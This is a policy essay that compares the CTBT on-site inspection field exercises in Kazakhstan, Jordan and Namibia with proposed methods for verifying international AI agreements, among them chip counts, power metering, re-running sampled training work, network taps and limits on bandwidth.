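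Once the weather improved, Arcania agreed to let a helicopter measure gamma radiation over the no-fly zone, on condition that the inspectors left their cameras and binoculars behind. Johnson (2008) reports in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* that there was also talk of putting blinds on all the windows. The Arcanians evidently worried more about what inspectors might see than about what a spectrometer might record. A real state with uranium dust on the ground might well worry more about the spectrometer.

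By 12 September, when the team sent its progress report, it had found several clues that the organisers had planted: trucks beside a borehole where nobody was building anything, a patch of scraped ground, an isolated orange trailer and tent, and a new-looking concrete platform over another borehole. The inspectors could not tell whether these formed a pattern. They gave priority to three areas but declined to rule out others, which annoyed the Arcanians.

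The hardest dispute concerned an area the team had wanted to enter since 1 September. Arcania had closed it, saying it was clearing unexploded shells. On 15 September it announced that the work was finished, and at the same meeting declared a restricted-access site of 2 by 2 kilometres there. It also dictated which routes the inspectors could take and where they could go outside the site. Wang accepted the restricted site but argued that the treaty gave Arcania no right to impose the other limits. Walker said, "Take it or leave it!" Wang said his team would leave and start packing the next day.

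That evening Wang spoke to the exercise's Director-General by teleconference. He then offered Walker a compromise, an extra flight over the restricted site with gamma equipment, and Walker accepted it.

This is roughly how managed access should work, since the state kept people out of a sensitive place and gave the inspectors another way to examine it. But the flight was only a partial substitute, because it might have found contaminated soil but probably not a sealed test that had leaked only a little xenon. The dispute had also taken time. If there had been an explosion on 22 August, about 42 per cent of its iodine-131 would have remained when the inspectors arrived in the country and about 12 per cent by 15 September.

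Both sides also had a reason to settle that they would not have had in a real inspection. The Commission had spent about 6 million dollars and brought some 200 people to the steppe, and nobody wanted the exercise to end halfway through. A state that had really tested a bomb might have wanted the inspection to end early.

### What the instruments proved

The seismologists had the best results. They set up 28 small arrays, which Wang said covered 80 to 90 per cent of the area. On 10 and 11 September the arrays detected and located small explosions that the organisers had not arranged. Local people had apparently set them off at the edge of the area, and each was equivalent to only kilograms of dynamite. Magnetic mapping and other surveys picked up traces of real Soviet tests, some more than twenty years old.

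The evidence on radioactivity is much weaker. Wang told *Arms Control Today* that the team would have found relevant radionuclides if they had been there. But the Kazakh hosts, possibly backed by the site's former operators in Russia, did not let the team take soil samples or analyse the air samples it collected, so the organisers had to invent the laboratory results.

The hosts imposed this ban because of real safety and security concerns about a real test site, not as part of the scenario. It ruled out one of the main techniques for identifying a nuclear explosion. The ban is better evidence of how a government might behave than anything the invented Arcanians did, though it is only one case and a host has no treaty obligations in an exercise.

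*On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* lists which techniques have been tried in the exercises. Summers and Bramnik, who wrote it, both work on exercise planning for the Commission.

| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Availability for Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma measurements | Limited | Full | Full |
| Sampling and analysis | Limited | Full | Full |
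| Xenon measurement | None | Full or partial | Full |
| Argon-37 measurement | Demonstration only | Full or partial | Off-site analysis only; field instrument in development |
| Listening for aftershocks | Full, 30 stations | Full, 50 stations | Full |
| Surveys with artificial seismic waves | None | Partial | Full |
| Drilling | None | None | Concept only |

In 2008 the borrowed gamma equipment did not meet Working Group B's specifications, and the team did not measure xenon, which is often the substance most likely to escape from an underground test. Wang's confidence therefore depended on instruments that nobody had tried on fresh debris at the site.

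No published account of the 2008 or 2014 exercise seems to describe inspectors using a germanium spectrometer in restricted mode. Some handheld instruments in 2008 may have been limited to a short list of isotopes, which would help explain why they misidentified caesium-137 as iodine-132. The first Osiris spectrometer was at the 2014 exercise in Jordan, but this does not show that its data filter was on or that the inspected state relied on the filter. The exercises are good evidence that inspectors can operate spectrometers in the field, but they provide very little evidence about whether restricted spectrometers would find a test.

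### Arguments the manual had not settled

Working Group B had agreed on a 174-page test manual for the 2008 exercise. But the draft of the real manual had reached 766 pages by 2005 and was full of unresolved points. During the exercise, the two sides argued over whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. They also did not know whether inspectors who accidentally collected information outside their mandate had to delete everything from that field mission or only the irrelevant part.

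The answer matters a great deal for gamma measurements, because if a single uranium peak obliged the team to delete a whole day's data, a state could get rid of an inconvenient zirconium-95 peak in the same spectrum. A spectrometer that reported only the relevant radionuclides would largely avoid this problem, so measurement restrictions can protect the inspectors' evidence as well as the state's secrets. *Arms Control Today* warned that unresolved points like these could complicate a real inspection or even provide a pretext for ending it.

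Restricting satellite navigation turned out to be unnecessary. Some states did not want inspectors to use it because it would give the exact positions of sensitive sites. The team used it throughout the exercise without any trouble, and by then many mobile phones and public satellite images offered the same information.

During the exercise, impurities in the local diesel repeatedly stopped the Commission's computer-controlled generators and cut off the camp's electricity, while the rugged Kazakh generators ran without trouble. Bringing its own generators is therefore not always the safer choice for a team. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* notes that reviews of the exercise found many elements of an inspection that still needed development, more than the Commission could work on at once.

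### Jordan and the smaller exercises

The Commission prepared for Jordan by practising an inspection in parts. It rehearsed the launch in April 2012 and the arrival and departure in September. Sweeney reports clear progress in logistics since 2008, but participants wanted more attention to health and safety and to equipment checks at the base. The September exercise left out measurements and sampling. For the next one, planned for May and June 2013, the organisers wanted inspectors to choose equipment because they needed it for their search, rather than because someone wanted to demonstrate it.

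The Jordanian exercise lasted five weeks and covered 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea. According to Oleson's *On-site inspections* (2015), an article in *EARTH* magazine, it involved more than 200 people and 150 tonnes of equipment. The planners spent several years on the scenario. They began with the signals that the sensor network would detect from a real test and worked backwards to what inspectors should find on the ground.

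In the field laboratory, some of the gamma equipment failed and was difficult to repair. Salvi, Lorenzelli and colleagues, of the Italian research agency ENEA, report that the laboratory temporarily used an unshielded portable germanium detector to keep up with the samples. An unshielded detector also counts radiation from the ground and walls, which can hide a weak peak. If the background were ten times higher, a sample would have to be about three times as radioactive for the detector to find it in the same time. The Italian team later built a lead shield that lowered the background.

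Walker, who had obstructed the inspectors in 2008, headed the evaluation team in Jordan. Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014) quotes his preliminary verdict that "on its own terms, the exercise has been successful" and was a clear improvement on Kazakhstan. The qualification is fair, because inspectors can follow the procedures and recognise the planted evidence in an exercise that doesn't test how a determined violator would react.

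The Commission held another preparatory exercise in Austria in 2019 and a smaller one in 2023. In 2024 it went to Hungary for what Scoop describes as its fifth build-up exercise, which used complex scenarios to test techniques and procedures. The radiation specialists learned mostly practical lessons from the last two. Nadalut and colleagues mention better field tablets and clearer procedures for collecting and handing over samples. They say the portable germanium detectors can start measuring within 24 hours of deployment. That leaves little room for improvement, and any serious delay would now come mostly from access negotiations.

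### Uranium in the Namibian soil

CTBTO first planned to hold the third large exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025 (*Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), but in November 2025 it confirmed Namibia as the host instead (CTBTO, 2025). Africanews reported on 5 November that the exercise was under way (*Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026).

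The inspectors enter the country at Walvis Bay and are based in Swakopmund. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives the search area as about 900 square kilometres. Robert Floyd told Chernenko, in the interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that the participants come from more than 60 countries. He said an international group wrote the scenario and placed physical evidence in the area without using nuclear material. Some participants play the inspected state and others play the states that requested the inspection.

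The area is unusually well suited to testing restricted spectrometers. Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) reports that it stretches to the Rössing uranium mine and that some of its soil is naturally rich in uranium. Inspectors could place a restricted spectrometer and an ordinary one side by side on this soil to see whether the restricted one misidentified uranium as niobium-95.

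This would test for false alarms but not missed detections, because the ground contains no fresh fission products and the organisers supply artificial data for them instead. It is unclear whether any spectrometer in Namibia runs in restricted mode.

### How a state could run out the clock

In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the treaty. Opponents argued, among other things, that small tests could escape detection. Managed access gives sceptics a further argument, because inspectors might still miss a test that the sensor network had detected.

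A state that had tested a bomb could obstruct inspectors while appearing to follow the rules. It could declare a restricted-access site over the test shaft and, each time the team asked to enter, ask why the work could not be done from outside. It could then negotiate over the number of inspectors, their route and the settings of their spectrometer. The treaty sets no deadline for these talks. Arcania kept inspectors out of one area for two weeks just by saying it was unsafe.

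Suppose that the inspectors could have measured a contaminated patch nine days after the explosion, but that negotiations hold them up for another 30 days:

| Radionuclide | Left after 9 days | Left after 39 days | Counting time on day 39 to match one hour on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 46% | 3.4% | About 180 hours |
| Barium-140 | 61% | 12% | About 26 hours |
| Zirconium-95 | 91% | 66% | About 2 hours |

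The last column applies to a trace so weak that an hour's measurement on day 9 would only just have detected it. Quadrupling the counting time only doubles the sensitivity, because the detector collects four times as many counts from the isotope but the uncertainty in the background doubles. If an isotope has faded to a fraction *f* of its earlier strength, inspectors therefore need to count for 1/*f*² times as long. After the 30-day delay, iodine-131 has 7.4 per cent of its day 9 strength, so the one-hour measurement would have to last about 180 hours (1/0.074²). Even that would not be enough, because the iodine would continue to decay during the measurement.

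A 30-day delay would barely affect zirconium-95. Its decay product, niobium-95, would be about 2.7 times as active on day 39 as on day 9, so a state that stalled for a month would make this part of the evidence easier to find.

But iodine and xenon are more likely than zirconium to reach the surface. Xenon-133, with a half-life of 5.2 days, would fall to about 2 per cent of its day-nine level. Delay therefore helps a state that has tested most if the test was well sealed, because the little evidence that escaped decays. Argon-37 is the main exception among the gases, since its half-life is 35 days and about 55 per cent of the day-nine amount would remain. Summers and Bramnik list a field instrument for it as still in development, so the inspectors might have to persuade the state that they could not analyse their samples on site, and then send them abroad.

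### What obstruction could not stop

The state could delay access to one site, but the treaty does not let it halt the rest of the inspection while the two sides argue. For those 30 days, the team could keep sampling gas and listening for aftershocks at the site's boundary. The treaty caps the size of such sites, so the boundary would be fairly close to anything inside. In Kazakhstan, the seismic arrays located a few kilograms of explosive without needing access to a particular building or borehole.

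The state would also have to defeat several techniques at once. If, for illustration, four techniques each had an independent 40 per cent chance of finding good evidence, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. If the state blocked two of them, the chance would fall to 64 per cent, which is still a serious risk for a violator. The real chances are not independent, however. Deep burial in suitable rock could reduce the leakage of both xenon and iodine, so a team that found neither would have learned little more than a team that had looked for only one.

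Citing a 2012 US National Academies report, Chalmers and Wingo judge that an inspection is highly likely to find evidence of a nuclear explosion larger than about 100 tonnes of TNT. That success rate would require the team to know roughly where to look and to be able to work there freely, so the figure is best read as what the techniques can do rather than what they would achieve against a hostile state.

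The same Academies report concluded that a state wanting to be 90 per cent sure of evading the seismic network would have to keep its explosion below 100 tonnes. Floyd's figure of 500 tonnes is the size at which an explosion can be reliably detected anywhere in the world. An explosion between the two, of 300 tonnes for example, might escape notice, but the state could not count on it.

Inspectors would find it harder to locate a test below 100 tonnes, and they might never be asked to look for it. Floyd told Chernenko that the sensor network will become more sensitive but will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. Such tests could still be useful to a state with nuclear weapons. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that a yield of a few tens of kilograms might be enough to check an old design, although major improvements to a warhead might need larger tests, which are easier to detect.

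The duty to offer alternatives gives the inspectors some leverage over a stalling state. In Kazakhstan, it got them a gamma flight they could not have demanded. But a guilty state can choose an alternative it expects to find nothing, such as a gamma flight over a test that leaked only xenon. The inspectors would then have to explain in their report why the offer was inadequate, how long the state had kept them waiting, and what had decayed in the meantime.

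An innocent state would usually have good reason to compromise to avoid such a report, but a guilty one might prefer it to letting the inspectors find debris. That choice would depend on how the state expected the 51 members of the Executive Council to react, and the exercises offer little guidance on that. When the Commission rehearsed the launch of an inspection in April 2012, the organisers simulated the Council's decisions themselves. Summers and Bramnik also write that the planners in Namibia need ways to speed up, disturb or steer the inspection so that the exercise meets its objectives. In a real inspection, nobody could step in this way to end a deadlock.

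## What inspectors of an AI data centre would measure and what its owner would protect

A forbidden calculation in an AI data centre may leave only files, which the owner can delete, whereas a nuclear explosion leaves traces that inspectors can still find months later. Inspectors of a data centre would therefore depend heavily on the machines and on records of what they did as they ran. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect this evidence, mostly since 2023, but many of the tools still exist only as designs.

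### Chips, operations and weights

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. In an AI data centre, AI chips do most of the computing. These processors do many simple multiplications and additions at once, each of which counts as one operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it might reach 40 per cent of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data.

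An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, chips run enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights a little after each batch. Using the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little computing compared with training, but a popular service can need thousands of chips.

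The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each and the time they run. If 10,000 chips each do 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10^25 operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, proposes checking only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Lower limits would intrude on ordinary companies and perhaps even home computers.

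### What an agreement might need checked

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose one of the stricter agreements in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research, but acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026) considers a milder arrangement, in which the two countries would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it.

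Under either agreement, inspectors would want to know how many chips a site has, whether a training run exceeded the limit, and whether anyone has moved or altered the chips. The number of chips caps how much computing the site can do in a given time. If the limit were 10^25 operations, a site with 100 chips working at the speed above would need almost eight years to reach it. Unless the site was working with others, inspectors would need to do little more than check occasionally that it had not acquired more chips. A site with 10,000 chips could reach the limit in 29 days, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been doing.

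Baker and colleagues would have owners declare their large groups of chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the declarations are true and complete, and that the declared work is allowed. Measurements at declared sites cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would address this mainly by tracking chips from the factory onwards, since few companies make the chips and a secret building may be hard to find.

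The usual model for such inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one the agency uses. An article in War on the Rocks draws instead on the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. It proposes a joint secretariat that would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access if the evidence suggested a violation.

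### What the owner would protect

The weights are probably the owner's most valuable secret. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying for the training. The training methods take even less space, and an inspector who glimpsed a piece of code might remember it.

The owner would also have to protect its customers, whose questions may contain medical records or company plans. Some customers may be soldiers or spies. As War on the Rocks points out, the same chips may do permitted research, run commercial products, analyse intelligence and support military programmes. The physical layout would need protection too, because a plan of the cooling and power supply would help a competitor and could help a saboteur.

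Researchers disagree about how sensitive a simple inventory would be. Baker and colleagues think a list of data centres and their chips would reveal much less than a record of their use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. War on the Rocks warns that inventories and patterns of use could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Both may be right, since a single count reveals fairly little but daily records over several years could reveal a lot, especially to someone who also has satellite images and hiring data. Future AI systems might also extract more from stored records than anyone can today.

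Concerns about trade secrets have damaged arms control before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. It recommends trial inspections that are designed to protect trade secrets and cover only the largest groups of chips.

| Tool | What it could establish | What it could expose | How far it has got |
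|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | How many chips are present, and whether they are the ones declared | The size and layout of the site, and where the chips came from | Usable now, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Cameras and seals | Whether chips have left or someone has opened a server | Layout, routines and visitors | Cameras usable now; Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as still to be designed |
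| Power meters | Whether the chips worked harder than declared | Work schedules and spare capacity | Suitable sensors still to be designed or chosen; analysis unsolved |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether declared work gives the declared results | Weights, training methods and data | Needs computers both sides trust, and better tests for faked work |
| Network taps | Whether the data moving between chips fits the declared work | Almost everything, including weights and customer data | Taps still to be designed or chosen; analysis unsolved |

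### Counting chips and watching the doors

With eight chips to a server, a site with 10,000 chips has 1,250 servers. Inspectors could check the owner's list by opening only some of them. If 5 per cent of the listed chips were missing, a random sample of 60 chips from the list would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^60). Finding chips that are not on the list would take more work, because inspectors would have to search the building.

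After the first count, cameras could show whether anyone removes chips. They could do much of this from doors and loading bays, without filming computer screens or the arrangement of the servers. Seals on the servers would give extra assurance, but someone would have to check and renew them whenever technicians opened a server to replace a failed chip. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, there would be about ten replacements a week.

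*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also summarises earlier assessments. Wasil and colleagues judged in 2024 that physical inspection needs some more research but no fundamental breakthrough. Brundage and colleagues described a much more demanding level of auditing that they did not consider feasible yet, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Inspectors could therefore start counting chips fairly soon, but would find it much harder to establish that nobody had tampered with them.

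Serial numbers could also cause political trouble. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions. A Chinese owner might not mind revealing how many chips it has but strongly object to revealing serial numbers that would let American officials trace the dealer who sold them. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported advanced chips to have a location-tracking mechanism. The Senate put a companion version in its annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

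Inspectors could track a chip by measuring how quickly it replies to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could use it to send replies from somewhere else. They think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on this method.

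### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can try to account for all the chips' working time. A site with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days in 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 289,000 chip-days. If inspectors can confirm that permitted work took up more than 68 per cent of the available time, too little remains for a forbidden run of that size.

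The result depends on how efficiently the owner can use the chips. If its engineers reached 60 per cent of the theoretical speed instead of 40, a forbidden run would take only about 193,000 chip-days, and inspectors would have to account for 79 per cent of the chips' time. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable speed as an unsolved problem. Unexplained time also adds up across sites. If ten such sites each had 10 per cent of their time unexplained, together they would have enough for three forbidden runs, although splitting a run between distant sites would slow it down.

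Power meters can help because a busy H100 draws up to 700 watts and an idle one perhaps 100. If the owner declares that 2,000 of its 10,000 chips are idle, the chips together should draw at most about 5.8 megawatts. A reading of 7 megawatts would show the declaration was false. The inspectors would learn when the site was busy, but nothing about the weights or the customers.

A busy chip may be doing either training or inference, and the total power does not show which. The pattern of power use might, since thousands of chips work and pause together in a large training run, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its customers' day. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify the work from power readings if a state were trying to deceive the inspectors. Temporary access to the owner's code would help, because inspectors could record what each kind of work looks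 like in the readings, but it would also expose the training methods.

An owner could also declare a wasteful version of a permitted program, run an efficient one and use the time saved for something else. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow or uses less power than the meters record. They expect small violations to fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

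### Running part of the work again

To check whether a declared training run happened as described, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The owner would save the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some of these intervals at random, run the declared program on the declared data from the weights saved at the start of each, and check whether the result roughly matched the next saved weights. An exact match is not always possible, because chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

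Suppose a month's training on 10,000 chips is divided into 10,000 intervals, and the owner has falsified a tenth of them. If repeating a false interval always exposes it, inspectors who repeat 30 intervals chosen at random have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. A cluster of 100 similar chips could repeat these in nine days. If the owner has falsified only 1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would have to repeat about 300 intervals, taking 90 days, to reach 95 per cent.

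Repeating declared work will not always expose a false interval. According to Baker and colleagues, an owner might be able to fabricate results that pass the test, and tests that detect such fakes need more research. Repeating declared work also cannot reveal undeclared work, so inspectors also have to account for the chips' time.

Inspectors would have to repeat the work with the owner's weights, code and data, which the owner most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues propose a special cluster with divided control. The inspectors would supply and run the computers in an inner room, so the owner could not tamper with the test. The owner's side would control the outer room. Its guards would search people as they left, supervise the operators so that their screens showed only what they should, and limit what went out by cable. A metal enclosure might be necessary to block radio signals. If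 only a pass or fail left the building for each of 30 intervals, the inspectors would take away 30 bits, while the model in the earlier example contains 1.6 trillion.

A cluster like this would need no new kind of chip, but Baker and colleagues list building the cluster among the tasks ahead. They would also have the owner's staff continuously accompany inspectors who check equipment elsewhere in the data centre, as in nuclear arms control.

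### Tapping the network or narrowing it

A network tap is a device that copies data travelling between servers or chips. During training, chips constantly exchange calculated adjustments to the weights, so a random sample of this traffic could show whether they were doing the work the owner had declared. Unlike repeating a calculation, sampling could also reveal undeclared work. But the traffic may also contain weights and customers' questions, so inspectors probably could not take the recordings off site. Secure computers would have to analyse them and release only the result.

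The owner would worry that the tap hid a transmitter, and the inspectors that the owner had altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use one simple, public design that each has examined. The owner could scan every device, take some apart, watch the manufacturing and keep the devices off the internet. The inspectors could put the devices in enclosures that show tampering and check a random sample. Nobody can yet prove from the traffic that a group of chips did only the declared work.

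Scher and Thiergart think limiting the traffic is more promising than recording it. They give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection can carry tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, but not the adjustments that a large training run has to send between groups of chips. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

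The model with 100 billion weights illustrates why this might work. One full exchange of adjustments is about 200 gigabytes, which would take 5.6 hours at 10 megabytes a second. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take 63 years. If engineers could exchange adjustments only once every 500 steps, however, the total would fall to about 46 days, and inspectors would need a stricter limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, even these less frequent exchanges would take nearly 13 years, while the connection could still carry around 25,000 tokens a second to customers. The limit would also protect the owner, because a thief would need 23 days to send the weights out. It would not protect customers' questions, which are short enough to send out quickly.

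Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably set up such limits with minor changes to existing technology. The main threat is progress in training across distant sites, which might soon make a limit too generous even if it looked safe when governments signed the agreement.

The chips could also produce the evidence themselves. Some already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. This is one of the few trials of these ideas with a real AI developer, but it did not test whether the feature could withstand an attack by a hostile government. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand such an attack, because researchers found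 55 weaknesses in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024 alone. If the chips had to be replaced, four million new ones at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars.

### What governments and companies have agreed

No international agreement in force at the end of 2026 seems to give foreign inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry described talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*, 2026).

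In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China would be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Sharing test methods is much less intrusive than letting the other country run tests in one's own data centres.

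Even the incident channel would require both governments to first make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other, according to Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can support.

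Voluntary commitments go further in one respect, because they may let some outsiders work inside the companies. *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could give people outside a company more confidence in what it says about its models. But a company that admits them voluntarily can presumably also ask them to leave, and a rival government has no particular reason to trust them.

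The technology to verify an agreement may not be ready if governments suddenly want one. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, imagines an AI disaster after which an American president demands that China stop. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (2026), he says that no one could confirm with confidence, using today's technology, that China had done so. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful in 2024, when they thought that verifying many agreements was probably feasible even at short notice, with enough political will, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), urge the United States to speed up work on verification tools before it needs them.

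The two views are easier to reconcile if the agreement requires a complete halt. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects a pause agreed today to mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An inspector can check fairly easily that a known data centre is off, because its chips draw almost no power. Finding hidden data centres would remain difficult. Inspectors would need the more complicated tools later, when owners wanted to switch the chips back on for permitted work.

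## Which test-ban rules would work in an AI data centre

Published work has drawn lessons for AI from arms control, but none of it seems to go through the test ban's inspection rules one by one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) covers nuclear verification in general. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studies 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties. It borrows mainly the test ban's overall layout, in which sensors run all the time and inspectors go in when something looks wrong. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes equipment designed for rival governments that assume the worst of each other.

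The right-hand column of this table contains adaptations inferred from the treaty's rules, for which there seems to be no published source:

| Test-ban rule | Closest published proposal for AI | Unpublished adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of permitted techniques | Only facts agreed in advance leave the site (Cankaya) | List the answers inspectors may receive, and set dates for revising the list |
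| Equipment approved in advance | One public design that both sides have examined (Baker and colleagues) | Approve the sensor and its output, but let inspectors keep the detection software secret |
| Check on arrival | Guards, and random checks of installed equipment (Cankaya) | Repeat the check for as long as the equipment stays |
| Intrusive tools in stages | Monitoring first, inspections second (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | Collect evidence from the start, but analyse it in stages |
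| Cap on closed areas | Build AI data centres away from military sites (Scher and Thiergart) | Cap the number of closed chips in the whole country |
| Duty to offer alternatives | None | List acceptable alternatives and set a deadline |

### A list of answers and a secret detector

Paragraph 69 of the Protocol lists the techniques inspectors may use, so the inspected state knows in advance what it may face. An AI company would value the same certainty, but copying the list directly would be a mistake. It leaves out interviews with staff and access to records, while Baker and colleagues count interviews and whistleblower programmes among the simplest tools available for AI. The list is also hard to change, because adding a technique would take a formal amendment under Article VII of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and a single state can block an amendment by voting against it.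 A fixed list suits nuclear tests because the radiation they produce does not change, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI at 6 to 24 months.

States could instead list what inspectors may learn, such as whether a site has carried out an undeclared training run above a certain size. Better sensors would not change the meaning of that question. Each question on the list would have to be one that inspectors can answer by measurement. They can count operations, but deciding whether a model is dangerous would take judgement.

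Approving equipment in the open is harder for software that recognises AI training than for a spectrometer. An owner who has read the software can redesign the training to evade it, whereas a state cannot change the energy of its uranium's gamma rays. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips report once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It identified whether a chip was training a model with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them.

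In the last round, the disguises exploited the classifier's inner workings. One placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measuring periods, so that training never filled more than half of either. Some worked up to 94 per cent of the time. After learning from the other disguises in that round, the classifier caught 43 to 87 per cent of the runs that used a disguise it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari compare the last round to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator, and call it a disaster scenario. Under a rule like the test ban's, the owner might be entitled to receive the classifier.

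The two sides could approve the sensor and the format of its output, and let inspectors keep secret what the software was designed to detect and how it worked. If the device could send only one yes or no a day, even software written to steal data could send out no more than 365 bits a year, far too few to carry a model's weights. The owner would still have to make sure that the device had no other way to communicate.

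The check on arrival suits equipment that leaves with the inspectors after a few months. Monitoring devices might stay in the owner's building for years, so the inspectors would have as much reason to fear tampering as the owner has to fear spying. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, and the cabling of the network taps and sensors. Random inspections would check that the sensors still worked as specified. The draft assumes that neither side will trust a chip it did not make itself, even after inspecting it, so an intact seal would provide less assurance than it does at an airport.

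### Stages, closed halls and alternatives

In a data centre, inspectors could start with chip counts and power readings, then rerun samples of the declared work, and examine network traffic only if doubts remained. But last month's traffic will be gone by then unless someone recorded it, unlike an underground cavity, which will still be there when the Council allows drilling.

Cankaya's design would record the data from the start but leave it with the owner. The inspectors would receive only hashes, short codes that network taps calculate from the data. Altering the data changes its hash, but nobody can work back from a hash to the data. Later the inspectors could pick hashes at random, and the owner would have to put the matching data into a secure computer that gives an answer in an agreed form. The stages would then govern how much of the evidence anyone analyses, rather than how much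 is recorded.

The cap on closed areas would be useless if states copied it unchanged, because a whole data centre fits inside one restricted-access site of 4 square kilometres. A cap on the number of chips closed to inspectors would work better. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 operations a second and an owner may close 5 per cent of a site with 50,000 chips, the 2,500 closed chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations. But twenty such sites would have 50,000 closed chips, which could reach that total in 58 days if they could work together, so the cap would have to apply to the whole country.

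Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would reduce the need for closed halls. If a hall stayed closed, the test ban's rule letting inspectors place equipment up to the boundary would still help. It would be more useful there than it is for detecting gamma rays, because air absorbs the rays from a distant patch of soil, while a meter at the wall can measure the power flowing through a cable into the hall.

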